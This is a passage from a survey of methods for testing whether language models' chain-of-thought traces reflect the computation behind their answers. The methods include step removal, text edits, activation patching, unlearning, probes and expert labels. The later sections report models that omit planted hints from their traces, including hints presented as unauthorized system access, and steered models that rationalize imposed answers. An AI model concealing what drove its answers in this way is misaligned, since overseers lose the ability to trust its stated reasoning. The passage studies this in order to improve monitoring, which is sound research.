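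Zhao and colleagues still found that many steps had almost no effect under either condition. On MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, as did about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Scores were very uneven. For a 7B version of DeepSeek-R1 on AIME problems, they averaged about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3.

To check the scores, the researchers removed steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces and asked it to answer from what was left. It kept most of its accuracy without the lowest-scoring half of the steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed the highest-scoring ones. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on traces pruned in this way. Its MATH traces shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, a cut of one third, while accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper describes this as a 66% reduction, but 66% is the share that remained.)

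These results show that a model given a finished trace often doesn't need the low-scoring steps to reach its answer, but those steps may still have been useful while the model was writing the trace. Because the method forces an answer after each step, it may give low scores to early plans whose effects come later. Shifting numbers also works better on calculations than on a plan like "work backwards from the total".

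### Removing steps from frontier models' traces

Treatment-effect scores require access to a model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used a method that needs only the model's text, and applied it to 16 frontier models. They removed one sentence at a time from a trace and asked for the answer again. They call the share of removals that changed the answer "necessity". They also presented each sentence alone with the question, and call the share of sentences that recovered the original answer "sufficiency". Their overall score is

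necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

The table gives results for five of the models on GSM8K and on a sentiment test, where the model labels film reviews positive or negative.

| Model | Sentiment: necessity | Sentiment: sufficiency | GSM8K: necessity | GSM8K: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
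| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

The data only weakly support Basu and Chakraborty's conclusions that most frontier models write decorative reasoning and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the steps matter.

Low necessity can be hard to interpret, as Kimi-K2.5's results show. The model solved 96% of the GSM8K problems with a trace and 2% without one, so it clearly needed to write something, but removing a single sentence almost never changed its answer. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" and suggest that the trace helps but its particular steps are interchangeable. A simpler explanation is that the remaining sentences still contained the result of the removed one.

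Redundancy could explain even the lowest figures, though they argue that it can't. They reason that if a trace contains k independent routes to the answer, removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so necessity is at most 1/k. They infer that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% would take at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd for a film review. But if necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1/necessity, so a necessity of 0.1% means *at most* 1,000 routes. Two routes are enough to make necessity 0 if either alone leads to the answer, because removing any one step leaves the other route intact.

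The highest figures have a different problem. Given the review and one sentence of its reasoning, o4-mini gave its original label only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between the two labels would match the original about half the time, so reliance on the trace can't explain such a low result. A more likely cause is that many responses contained no readable answer and were counted as changes. The study had already corrected a similar fault on a test of news topics, where an error in the program that extracts answers had given Claude Opus a necessity of 73% instead of 3.5%.

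The comparison between kinds of training is also imperfect, because the two DeepSeek-R1 models are distilled versions, made by ordinary fine-tuning on R1's traces.

### Why an answer may stay the same

An unchanged answer may reflect redundancy, but it may also mean that the model detected the edit and corrected it. In one of Aravindan and Kejriwal's examples, the edited solution stated that 40 − 7 = 89. Gemini 3 Flash labelled this a typo, recalculated the result as 33 and reached the right answer. A test based only on the final answer would record no effect, even though the model had clearly processed the edited step.

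Models trained to reason often recover from edits to their written steps. Von Recum and colleagues tested nine such models on problems that all of them could solve. They made seven kinds of edit, including false facts, wrong steps and unrelated text from Wikipedia, at five points in each trace, and sampled eight continuations after each edit. In most cases, the models still got the right answer in a majority of the continuations. But the edits changed the reasoning in ways that the final answers alone would not show. Sentences expressing doubt, such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right", became more common right after an edit and returned to their usual frequency within about five sentences. QwQ-32B's traces grew by 16% after a wrong step and by 167% after the Wikipedia text.

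Models can also correct an error without mentioning it, which is much harder to distinguish from ignoring the trace. Jia and Mu sort continuations into three groups. In error propagation, the model ends with a wrong answer. In self-correction, it points out the error. In silent bypass, it gets the right answer without mentioning the error. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

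| Test | Accuracy before editing | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The last column is reliable, since it depends mainly on whether the answer is wrong, and two human annotators agreed on it in all 500 cases they checked. The split between bypass and self-correction is unreliable. Jia and Mu used a language model to make it, and rewording the model's instructions changed the bypass rate for the same continuations from 4.0% to 89.2%.

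Jia and Mu conclude that the model ignores its trace on easy tasks and relies on it for hard ones. The GSM8K result fits that account, but the model may instead have silently corrected the error, because the wrong product contradicts numbers still in the question. Xin makes a similar point about Aravindan and Kejriwal's finding that large models resist errors better. But in the box task, the replacement arrangement looks possible, and a model can recover only by redoing every earlier swap. No model recovered in more than 6% of cases. An edit that the model can't easily check therefore gives better evidence about whether it relies on its trace than an obvious mistake does.

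### Why an answer may change

A model's answer can change after an edit because the model copied the edited result rather than reasoned from it. If a researcher changes the last line of the pens trace to "36 − 5 = 32" and the model answers 32, it used that line, but the test doesn't show whether it used the multiplication. Changing 36 to 46 is more informative because the model still has to subtract 5 to reach 41.

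Some edits also work more like suggestions than reasoning steps. Jia and Mu's edits to multiple-choice traces include confident statements such as "the answer is clearly (B) Golgi apparatus", which no model wrote unprompted. A model that then picks B may be deferring to the claim.

Inserting odd text can even lead a model to an answer unrelated to that text. In one of Aravindan and Kejriwal's problems, a person does 30 squats and adds five each day. The partial solution already contained the right answer, 45, when the researchers added "The problem author thinks 40+5=4." Ministral 8B answered 60. It had reinterpreted the problem so that the daily increase itself grew by five, rather than adopting the false equation. A measure that counts any changed answer would record this as reliance on the edited step, but the intervention faithfulness rate wouldn't.

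Paraphrasing should be a harmless control, and it was in Lanham and colleagues' experiments, but von Recum and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy more consistently than any of their other edits, including those that introduced false statements. The paraphrased traces kept their content but lost most of their expressions of doubt. The models then continued in the same confident style, and for most of them, paraphrasing only the first tenth of the trace shortened the reasoning by about 60%. For these models, the effect of a paraphrase has to count as part of the disturbance any edit causes.

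If the answer follows the edit exactly, this shows only that the model used the written step after the edit. Xin notes that the model may have been doing a parallel calculation internally. The edit also doesn't show whether the trace left out something that influenced the answer. Researchers usually test for such omissions by planting hints in the question.

### Changing a premise instead of a step

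Most of these difficulties arise because nobody knows in advance which steps depend on which information. In formal logic problems, the correct proof supplies that knowledge. Nakamura (2026), in *Interventional Grounding Audits*, uses ProntoQA, a set of artificial problems with premises such as these:

- Alex is a wumpus.
- Every wumpus is a tumpus.
- Every tumpus is large.

A model should first conclude that Alex is a tumpus and then that Alex is large. Nakamura replaces "tumpus" with an invented word, such as "glumpus", throughout the premises and runs the model again. If the model's first conclusion becomes "Alex is a glumpus", that step depends on the second premise. As a control, Nakamura rewords a premise without changing its meaning, for example from "All X are Y" to "Every X is a Y". A step counts as dependent only if the substitution changes its conclusion and the rewording doesn't.

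Because the proofs list the true dependencies, Nakamura could count the method's mistakes. On 50 problems solved by GPT-4o, 79.4% of the dependencies the method reported were real, and it found 82.0% of the real ones. Of the 39 false reports, 36 came from random variation in the model's output, which repeated runs could reduce. The rewording control made almost no difference, probably because the method converts each conclusion to a standard form before comparing it.

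All 33 missed dependencies involved premises like "Alex is a wumpus". If we replace "wumpus" everywhere, the first conclusion is still "Alex is a tumpus", even though it depends on that premise. Nakamura can detect these cases by changing the word in one premise only, but this breaks the argument and changes later steps. Before these knock-on effects were filtered out, only about 60% of the reported dependencies were real.

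Nakamura reports that 66% of the correctly solved problems contain a step that doesn't respond to a premise it should depend on, and calls this a "right answer, wrong reasoning" signal. As Nakamura acknowledges, every one of those cases comes from this blind spot, so the figure isn't evidence that GPT-4o reasoned wrongly. An earlier version of the paper gave 28%, and the figure rose after Nakamura corrected how the program matched the model's steps to the proof.

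Premise substitution shows whether the written steps change with the information in the problem. Like other changes to the question, it can't show whether the model took its final answer from those steps.

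## Changing the model's internals at a reasoning step

When researchers edit a written step, the model can detect the change and compensate for it. Researchers who have the model's weights can instead leave the text alone and change the numbers the network computes at that step. Outsiders can't run this test on closed models, because the developers don't release the weights.

### Copying a state from one run to another

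A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates at each of a series of layers. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at a later token use the activations at earlier ones, which is how a written 36 can influence the answer.

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. Suppose a model solves the pens problem with 3 boxes in the first run, writing "3 × 12 = 36", and with 4 boxes in the second, writing "4 × 12 = 48". A researcher saves the activations at the 48, repeats the first run through the 36, and replaces the activations there with the saved ones. The text still reads 36. If the model now answers 43 (48 − 5), the activations at that step carried the number into the answer. If it still answers 31, it may not have used the step, or the patch may have missed the place where the model stores the number.

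The predicted answer can differ from the answers of both runs. In an example from *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), one problem reaches 2 and then adds 3 to get 5, while the other reaches 12 and then takes a different second action, ending at 11. Copying the 12 into the first problem should give 15. On a 9-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, none of 384 such patches gave the predicted answer, and only 13 changed the answer. The model may not have used the intermediate value. But each patch replaced only one token, and the model may have spread the value over several.

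### The load-bearing-step test

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane used patches with predicted answers on steps that the model had written itself. Their problems are chains of lookups among invented words, which the model can't answer from memory. A simplified version might include these facts:

- The dax of Morvin is Grunkum.
- The fep of Grunkum is Tolbit.
- The fep of Pelk is Sarn.

The model must find the fep of the dax of Morvin. It should write "Step 1: Grunkum", then "Step 2: Tolbit", and answer Tolbit. In the changed version, the dax of Morvin is Pelk, so the answer is Sarn. The third fact, that the fep of Pelk is Sarn, is included from the start, so the model can still reach Sarn if only its first step changes.

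The researchers wrote 50 problems for each length from two to six lookups, or hops. They kept the runs with a correct answer in the required format, which left 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 of 250 for Qwen3-1.7B. For each step, they ran the changed version, saved the activations where the model wrote the new word, and copied them at one layer into the original run. They called a step causally load-bearing only if the final answer changed to the predicted answer.

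The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B. The patches in the first two rows are at layer 8 of 36, the study's main layer.

| What the researchers changed | Answers that became the target |
|---|---|
| Activations at the written step | 76.9% |
| Activations at a random position | 11.3% |
| Activations at the underlying fact in the question | 83% |
| Activations after the model had answered | 0% |
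| Activations at the step, using a word from another problem | 1–15% |
| The written word itself | 88.2% |

The third, fourth and fifth rows are the controls. Patching the fact in the question, before the model has written anything, estimates the highest rate that patching can reach. Patching after the answer should have no effect, and it had none. Patching with the word from another problem tests whether a patch simply puts its own word into the answer, which seldom happened.

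The difference between 76.9% and 11.3% is strong evidence that Qwen3-4B used most of its written steps on this task. The effect disappeared by layer 20, which suggests that the model gets a step's content from that step's early and middle layers when it processes later tokens.

### Does text editing overstate reliance?

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the steps. When they compared the two tests on the same steps, 111 steps produced the target only under text editing and 14 only under patching, a net difference of 11.4 points. This difference is too large to be due to chance, but it might be due to failed patches.

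A patch at layer 8 leaves the layers below it unchanged, so the original word can still affect later tokens through those layers, whereas a text edit replaces the word at every layer. Some patches were incomplete because the researchers had to cut the copied activations short when the two words had different numbers of tokens. For either reason, a patch could fail even at a step the model had used.

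The control on the underlying fact gives an idea of how often this happens. The paper states that patching a step achieves about 96% of what patching the fact does, but the raw rates, 76.9% for the step and 83% for the fact, give about 93%. Even layer 4, where the step rate was slightly higher at 78.3%, gives only 94%. If 83% is the most patching can achieve, it would score below text editing's 88.2% even if the two tests measured identical reliance.

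Of the 11.3 points between the overall rates, 5.2 are above the ceiling and 6.1 below it, so limits of the method could account for nearly half of the gap. This split is rough because the model has to write the whole trace again after a patch to the question, which gives it more chances to go wrong than a patch at a late step does. The rest of the gap may be real overstatement, since a model can follow an edited word that it would not otherwise have relied on.

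Qwen3-4B's rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every problem length, while Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 68% at two hops to 30% at six. The researchers interpret this drop as written reasoning turning into mere narration. But Qwen3-1.7B's text-editing rate was 9 to 19 points higher throughout, so it must also have fallen, from at least 77% to at most 49%. Both tests require the model to finish an unfamiliar chain of lookups after the change, and Qwen3-1.7B often failed on the original chains. It might therefore have used the patched step and then made a mistake. Checking this would require measuring how often it solves the changed problems without any intervention.

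Testing only successful runs adds to the uncertainty, because the small model's 120 runs may not be typical of its reasoning. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* avoids this problem by testing every run and recording separately whether the original answer was correct.

### Patches that can only restore the right answer

In many patching experiments, researchers have no alternative answer to predict. In the usual design, which *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes, they alter a question so that the model fails, then restore one activation from a successful run and check whether the right answer returns. But a model can return to the right answer in more than one way.

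Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used a variant of this design on GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems when it wrote a reasoning trace and 8.7% when told to give only the answer. The researchers copied the activations at single tokens of the trace into the answer-only run. At least one of these patches led to the right answer for 99.5% of the problems, including many where the trace had ended in a wrong answer. They conclude that single tokens can hold enough information to solve the problem.

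That figure counts the best of many attempts. The researchers tried patching every token of the trace at about half of the layers, which gives about 1,600 attempts for a 100-token trace in a 32-layer model. When they replaced the successful patches with random numbers of the same overall size, 20.7% still led to the right answer.

The patches may also have transferred a way of responding rather than a solution. Patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for patches from the numbers going into a calculation. Patches from the first quarter of the trace, where the model had done little of the work, did better than those from the last quarter. Patches from verbs and names often made the model write out its reasoning, and it could then solve the problem from scratch. Checking whether a patch produces a predicted wrong answer, like the 43 in the pens example, would distinguish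 these explanations, because a model that solved the original problem from scratch would not produce that answer.

### Removing a step from the weights

Unlike patching, which changes a single run, unlearning changes the model itself by training it further so that it becomes less likely to produce particular content. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) used unlearning in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* to test whether a written step reflects knowledge behind the model's answer. They argue that deleting a fact from the trace doesn't stop the model from recalling it.

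They first keep only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace. They split the trace into sentences and make a separate copy of the model for each one. Five rounds of training make that sentence's content words less likely, while a penalty discourages changes to the model's other outputs. They then ask each copy to answer without a trace. If any copy gives a new answer, the trace counts as faithful.

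For Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, unlearning changed the answer to 39.6% of the questions, while inserting a mistake into the trace changed 16.2%. Tutek and colleagues regard the unlearning figure as a lower bound on faithfulness, since a model might still reach the same answer in another way after losing one step. The figure is a lower bound only if the answers changed because the model lost the step's content, not because the unlearning training damaged the model.

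*Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two controls: unlearning an unrelated sentence of similar length, and unlearning the original step with its words shuffled. The table shows how often the answer changed, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Llama 3 model | Original step | Unrelated sentence | Shuffled step |
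|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 67.6% | 45.6% | 51.0% |
| 8B | 36.3% | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| 70B | 22.8% | 20.9% | 20.4% |

In one case, the model had answered that eyeglasses refract light. It changed its answer after unlearning a sentence about how long things take to decompose.

The original study did check for side effects. After each round, it asked 20 other questions, and on average about 95% to 99% of the answers stayed the same. But a low error rate per round can still add up. A five-step trace gives 25 chances for the answer to change, and if each carried an independent 2% risk of an accidental change, the chance of at least one would be

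1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40%.

Rounds on the same step aren't independent. Counting only one chance per step gives about 10%, so the 22.1% in the 8B model's first control is unsurprising. This also helps explain why the scores rose with the number of steps in both the controls and the original test.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues subtract the control rate from the original rate, which leaves 14.2 points for the 8B model and 1.9 for the 70B model. They suggest that larger models have more alternative routes to an answer. The subtraction can't identify which traces were faithful, because the answer to a question might change under both conditions even though the reasoning step did matter. The model also answers without writing a trace in this test, so the results can't show whether it used the step when it did write one.

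### Specifying the mechanism in advance

The tests described so far start from what the model wrote. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) start from the task instead. They propose that evaluators write down rules that any sound method of solving the task must satisfy, then use interventions to check whether the model's internals follow them. They call this symbolic-mechanistic evaluation and limit it to tasks with a well-defined method.

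Their demonstration uses translation from English into SQL, a language for querying databases. For the request "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the correct query is "SELECT website FROM backup", because the database's schema, which lists its tables and columns, has a table named "backup" with a column named "website". A sound method has to use the schema, because the request doesn't contain those names. The researchers trained two 33-million-parameter models, one with schemas and one without.

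They then prepared 100 pairs of prompts that differed in one word of the schema, and applied three rules to each pair:

1. Changing the word must shift the model's preference between the two possible column names by at least a set amount.
2. Restoring the original activations at that word, at a single layer, must undo at least 90% of the shift.
3. The layer that works must include the one that works most often across all the pairs.

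The model trained with schemas passed all three rules on 76% of the pairs, compared with 59% for the model trained without them. Habibi and colleagues contrast this 17-point gap with the smaller gap in how often the models named the right tables and columns (99.1% against 93.5%).

Other results in the same study weaken the demonstration. When each model was tested under its training conditions, the first got 94.0% of queries entirely correct and the second got 72.1%, a wider gap than the mechanism test found. When both were given a schema, the second model's score fell to 10.4%. Its internals therefore passed the test for schema use on most pairs even though the model could hardly use a schema.

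The rules may explain why. The first counts a shift in either direction, so a model that moves towards the wrong column can pass. The second is easy to satisfy at an early layer, where restoring the activations is nearly the same as restoring the word. The researchers acknowledge that they need tasks with known mechanisms to set their thresholds. The proposal is still useful in one respect, because it requires evaluators to state what would count as the right method before they look at the results.

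### When the answer is settled

If a model's answer is fixed before it writes its first step, the trace can't have produced that answer. Researchers usually look for an early answer with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the answer from the model's activations.

On arithmetic problems, the answer usually appears in the model's activations only during the trace. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Probes predicted Qwen2.5-7B's answer for A with 17.9% accuracy before the trace began and 97.4% accuracy during it. Consistent with this, patching activations in the trace often changed the final answer to the one the patch was expected to produce, while patching activations in the question had little effect.

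For simpler judgments, by contrast, a model's final answer can often be predicted before it writes the trace. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on the last token before the trace. The probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC nearly always above 0.9 on three kinds of yes/no question, including whether a statement about sport is plausible, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on logical deduction. Traces also improved accuracy most on logical deduction, as one would expect if the model works out those answers while writing.

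Difficulty seems to matter in much larger models too. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). It compared probes with a second model that read the trace and judged whether the trace had indicated an answer yet. On MMLU's exam questions, the probes could predict the answer long before the second model could. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions, both started near chance and improved more gradually. Stopping the trace once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy, so the skipped text was mostly unnecessary for the answer.

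A successful probe doesn't prove that the model has already decided, because the question alone may make the answer predictable. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), before a model had written any reasoning, probes predicted whether it would call an external tool with an AUROC above 0.9. But the prompt lists the available tools, so the probes may partly reflect whether one of them fits the request.

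Both studies also used steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the model towards one answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues changed up to 79% of decisions this way, while a direction from an unrelated task changed none. In one case, the user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. The unsteered model replied that it couldn't play music, while the steered model generated a justification for setting the volume to 100 and then did so. In Cox and colleagues' study, a model similarly supported a steered answer with the claim that Lionel Messi plays basketball.

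These results show that the direction influences the decision and that a model can rationalize an imposed answer in its trace. They are weaker evidence about when the model decides, because both studies kept steering while the model wrote. An early leaning can also change. On spotting anachronisms, one of Cox and colleagues' most predictable tasks, replacing the trace with a misleading one changed more than half of each model's answers.

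Probes can also detect the next word instead of the final answer. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) gave puzzles with several candidate answers to Qwen3.5-4B and probed the model just before it named a wrong candidate. The probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time and the eventual answer 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. Replacing those activations with ones from just before another candidate's name changed the next name in 70% of cases but the final answer in only 0.5%.

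The same team found the opposite on MMLU with Qwen3-8B. The final answer was easier for a probe to decode than the next option the model would mention, even before the trace had mentioned any option. The model, task and type of probe all differed, so the cause is unclear. Anyone who uses a probe to determine when a model made its decision should check that the probe isn't just predicting the next word.

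We should expect high probe accuracy at the end of a trace in any case. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that a shallow computation can compute the answer from the question and the finished trace, because the model has only one pass left to produce it.

### Interventions that change the mechanism

All of these interventions assume that the model works the same way during the experiment as it does normally. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's CoT*, found a case where this assumption fails. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in a fixed format, with steps such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the next sum became 641. Across 256 such problems, the next sum followed the change only 21.1% of the time.

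The researchers suspected that the model was detecting the inconsistency and taking the number from elsewhere. To test this, they recorded the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, during ordinary runs. They then forced the model to use those patterns after the edit. The sum now followed the edit 73.3% of the time. As a control, they imposed attention patterns from other edited runs, and the rate was 14.7%.

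Text editing therefore understated how much the model normally relies on this step. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane concluded the opposite for the step they studied. The difference in tasks may explain this, since a model can easily recompute a sum from the original numbers but needs another lookup for the invented words.

Patching can have the same problem. When Kang and colleagues patched the edited number at different layers, the sum mostly followed the change in layers 5 to 19 and mostly kept its original value outside that range. A researcher who tried only one layer could have concluded either that the sum depends on the edited number or that it doesn't.

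Part of the effect came from repetition. The trace contains 511 twice. Changing only the first copy altered the next sum 9.4% of the time, while changing both altered it every time. The final total appears three times. When the researchers changed only the last copy, the model always gave its original answer, which would normally suggest it was ignoring the written total. When they changed the last two copies, it gave the new total 99.2% of the time.

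## Testing the diagnostics against known cases

Diagnostics can contradict each other, as Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's findings on text editing contradict those of Kang and colleagues. Running more diagnostics on the same traces wouldn't show which is right, because two tests can agree and both be wrong. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, for instance, measures how far several faithfulness metrics agree as a model is optimized, but doesn't claim to verify any of them. Verifying a metric requires calibrating it against known cases.

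Researchers have created known cases by editing a model to hold a particular belief, by setting problems that the model can solve in only one way, and by choosing tasks on which a diagnostic should score zero. Others have asked experts to label ordinary traces.

### Models edited to hold a belief

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, proposed a way to score the metrics themselves. It uses pairs of explanations, u and v, where researchers already know that u is more faithful, and asks how often the metric agrees:

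diagnosticity = P(score(u) > score(v), given that u is more faithful than v).

A perfect metric scores 1, and a metric that assigns random numbers scores 0.5.

Testing a faithfulness metric requires pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful than the other, and these are hard to find. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create them by editing models. For example, they edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies answer no to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful only to the first. Because the answers are the same, a metric can't distinguish the two cases just by checking whether the explanation fits the answer.

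Another task asks how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. If an edit makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture, the answer is still 2, but for a different reason. A third task uses questions that take several steps of reasoning. In the main experiments, the researchers made the edits by stating the new facts in the prompt and supplied the explanations themselves instead of using the model's.

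The table shows the February 2025 version's results for the four edits that Lanham and colleagues introduced, on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma | Several steps, Qwen | Several steps, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Replacement with dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
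| Inserted mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 | 0.510 | 0.535 |

The dots test ranked 82% of the factual pairs correctly for Qwen and 28% for Gemma, so a difference between the two models' scores on it would mean very little. Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric, with every score above 0.5, but its highest was only 0.609. No metric did significantly better than chance on the multi-step questions, the task most like a reasoning benchmark.

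Zaman and Srivastava also found that yes/no versions of these metrics did much worse than versions that measure a change in probability. On Qwen's factual pairs, the dots test scored 0.008 as a yes/no metric. Much of the difference comes from the scoring rule, which counts a tie as a failure. A yes/no metric scores 0 if it gives both explanations the same verdict, and would average 0.25 if each verdict were a coin flip, so 0.5 isn't the right baseline.

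The known cases need checking too. If an edit worked, the edited model should assign a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. This held for nearly all the factual pairs, but for fewer than half the pairs in a fourth task, on country-capital analogies. Telling a model that Paris isn't the capital of France may not override what it learned in training. The study's highest score, 0.939, came from this task, but it is hard to count as a success because the labels may be reversed.

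Even where the edits worked, the explanations were short and the models hadn't written them. Error rates measured on a sentence about Rihanna may not apply to a 144-sentence solution to a MATH problem.

### Traces that experts have labelled

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) uses ordinary model-written traces. Experts labelled more than 1,000 of them, from four models and four subject areas, as faithful or unfaithful and marked the steps that supported their verdicts. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) used these labels to test the diagnostics.

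They found that the labels are closely tied to whether the answer is right:

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 682 | 107 |
| Wrong answer | 281 | 233 |

A crude rule that calls a trace unfaithful whenever its answer is wrong does fairly well on this benchmark. It flags 233 of the 340 unfaithful traces (69% sensitivity) and leaves 682 of the 963 faithful traces unflagged (71% specificity). For a yes/no rule, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here 0.70. A diagnostic with an AUROC of 0.70 on this benchmark may therefore have detected only wrong answers.

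To rule that out, Angdembay and colleagues tested each diagnostic separately on right and wrong answers. The table gives AUROCs for 633 traces from two open-weight models. The step-removal metric deletes one step at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability. A small change counts as a sign of unfaithfulness. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the question and the trace but not the answer key.

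| Diagnostic | All traces | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.696 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Step removal | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

Step removal did worse than chance, since traces that the experts considered unfaithful usually scored as more faithful than those they considered faithful. Among traces with correct answers, deleting a step changed the answer's probability by an average of 0.230 in the faithful traces and 0.405 in the unfaithful ones. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has really solved a problem can work out the answer again when a step is missing, whereas a justification written to fit an answer is more easily disrupted. The metric may therefore measure the effect of deletion accurately without measuring faithfulness.

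The experts who assigned the labels could only read the text, so they would have to give the same label to the sound working and the recalled answer to the pens problem. The judge also reads the text, so it may outperform the other diagnostics because it reads traces as the experts do, not because it detects what produced the answer.

However, the inversion of the step-removal metric doesn't depend on the experts. Angdembay and colleagues found it again in traces where they had used a hint to change the model's answer and so knew its cause. They also cite Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026), who found below-chance AUROCs for related metrics on constructed cases.

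Angdembay and colleagues tested whether constructed cases resemble the unfaithful traces that occur in ordinary use. They trained probes to recognize constructed unfaithful traces from the model's activations, then applied the probes to the expert-labelled traces. In one common construction, researchers tell the model to settle on an answer first and then write a justification. Probes trained on such traces, from seven models, didn't identify the traces that experts had called unfaithful. Probes trained on traces with a hidden hint did, but only for some models and some sources of questions. A diagnostic calibrated on instructed justifications could therefore have very low error rates on those and be useless on an ordinary benchmark.

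A benchmark's documentation can also introduce errors. Until July 2026, the guide to *FaithCoT-Bench*'s label codes reversed the codes for right and wrong answers. The labels themselves were sound, but anyone who followed the guide would have swapped the two groups in the table above.

### Planted hints

In the best-known faithfulness test, researchers plant a hint in the question so that they know one cause of the answer. Anthropic ran an influential version in 2025, giving DeepSeek-R1 and its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A, or invented metadata containing the answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that said the model had gained unauthorized access to the system and then gave the answer. When a model had used the hint, the researchers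 checked whether its trace acknowledged this.

Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1 in 39%. For the group of hints that includes the unauthorized access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

Anthropic also trained an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with rewards for correct answers to hard mathematics and programming problems. The mention rate rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA. In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded wrong answers that matched a planted hint. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

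Anthropic concluded that reasoning models often hide their true thought processes, but it noted that the set-up was contrived and that the questions were probably too easy to require a reasoning trace. On harder tasks, a model might have to write down its actual reasoning.

### Whether an omission is unfaithful

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating a trace as an explanation of the model's behavior without further checks. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that much of the evidence against traces comes from tests with planted hints, which confuse an unfaithful trace with an incomplete one. A short text can't record everything that happens inside a large network, so a trace might describe the reasoning accurately and still leave out the hint.

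The paper first reproduces the usual result that most traces that follow a hint don't mention it, with a rate of at least 80% in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It then gives three arguments that many of these traces are faithful anyway.

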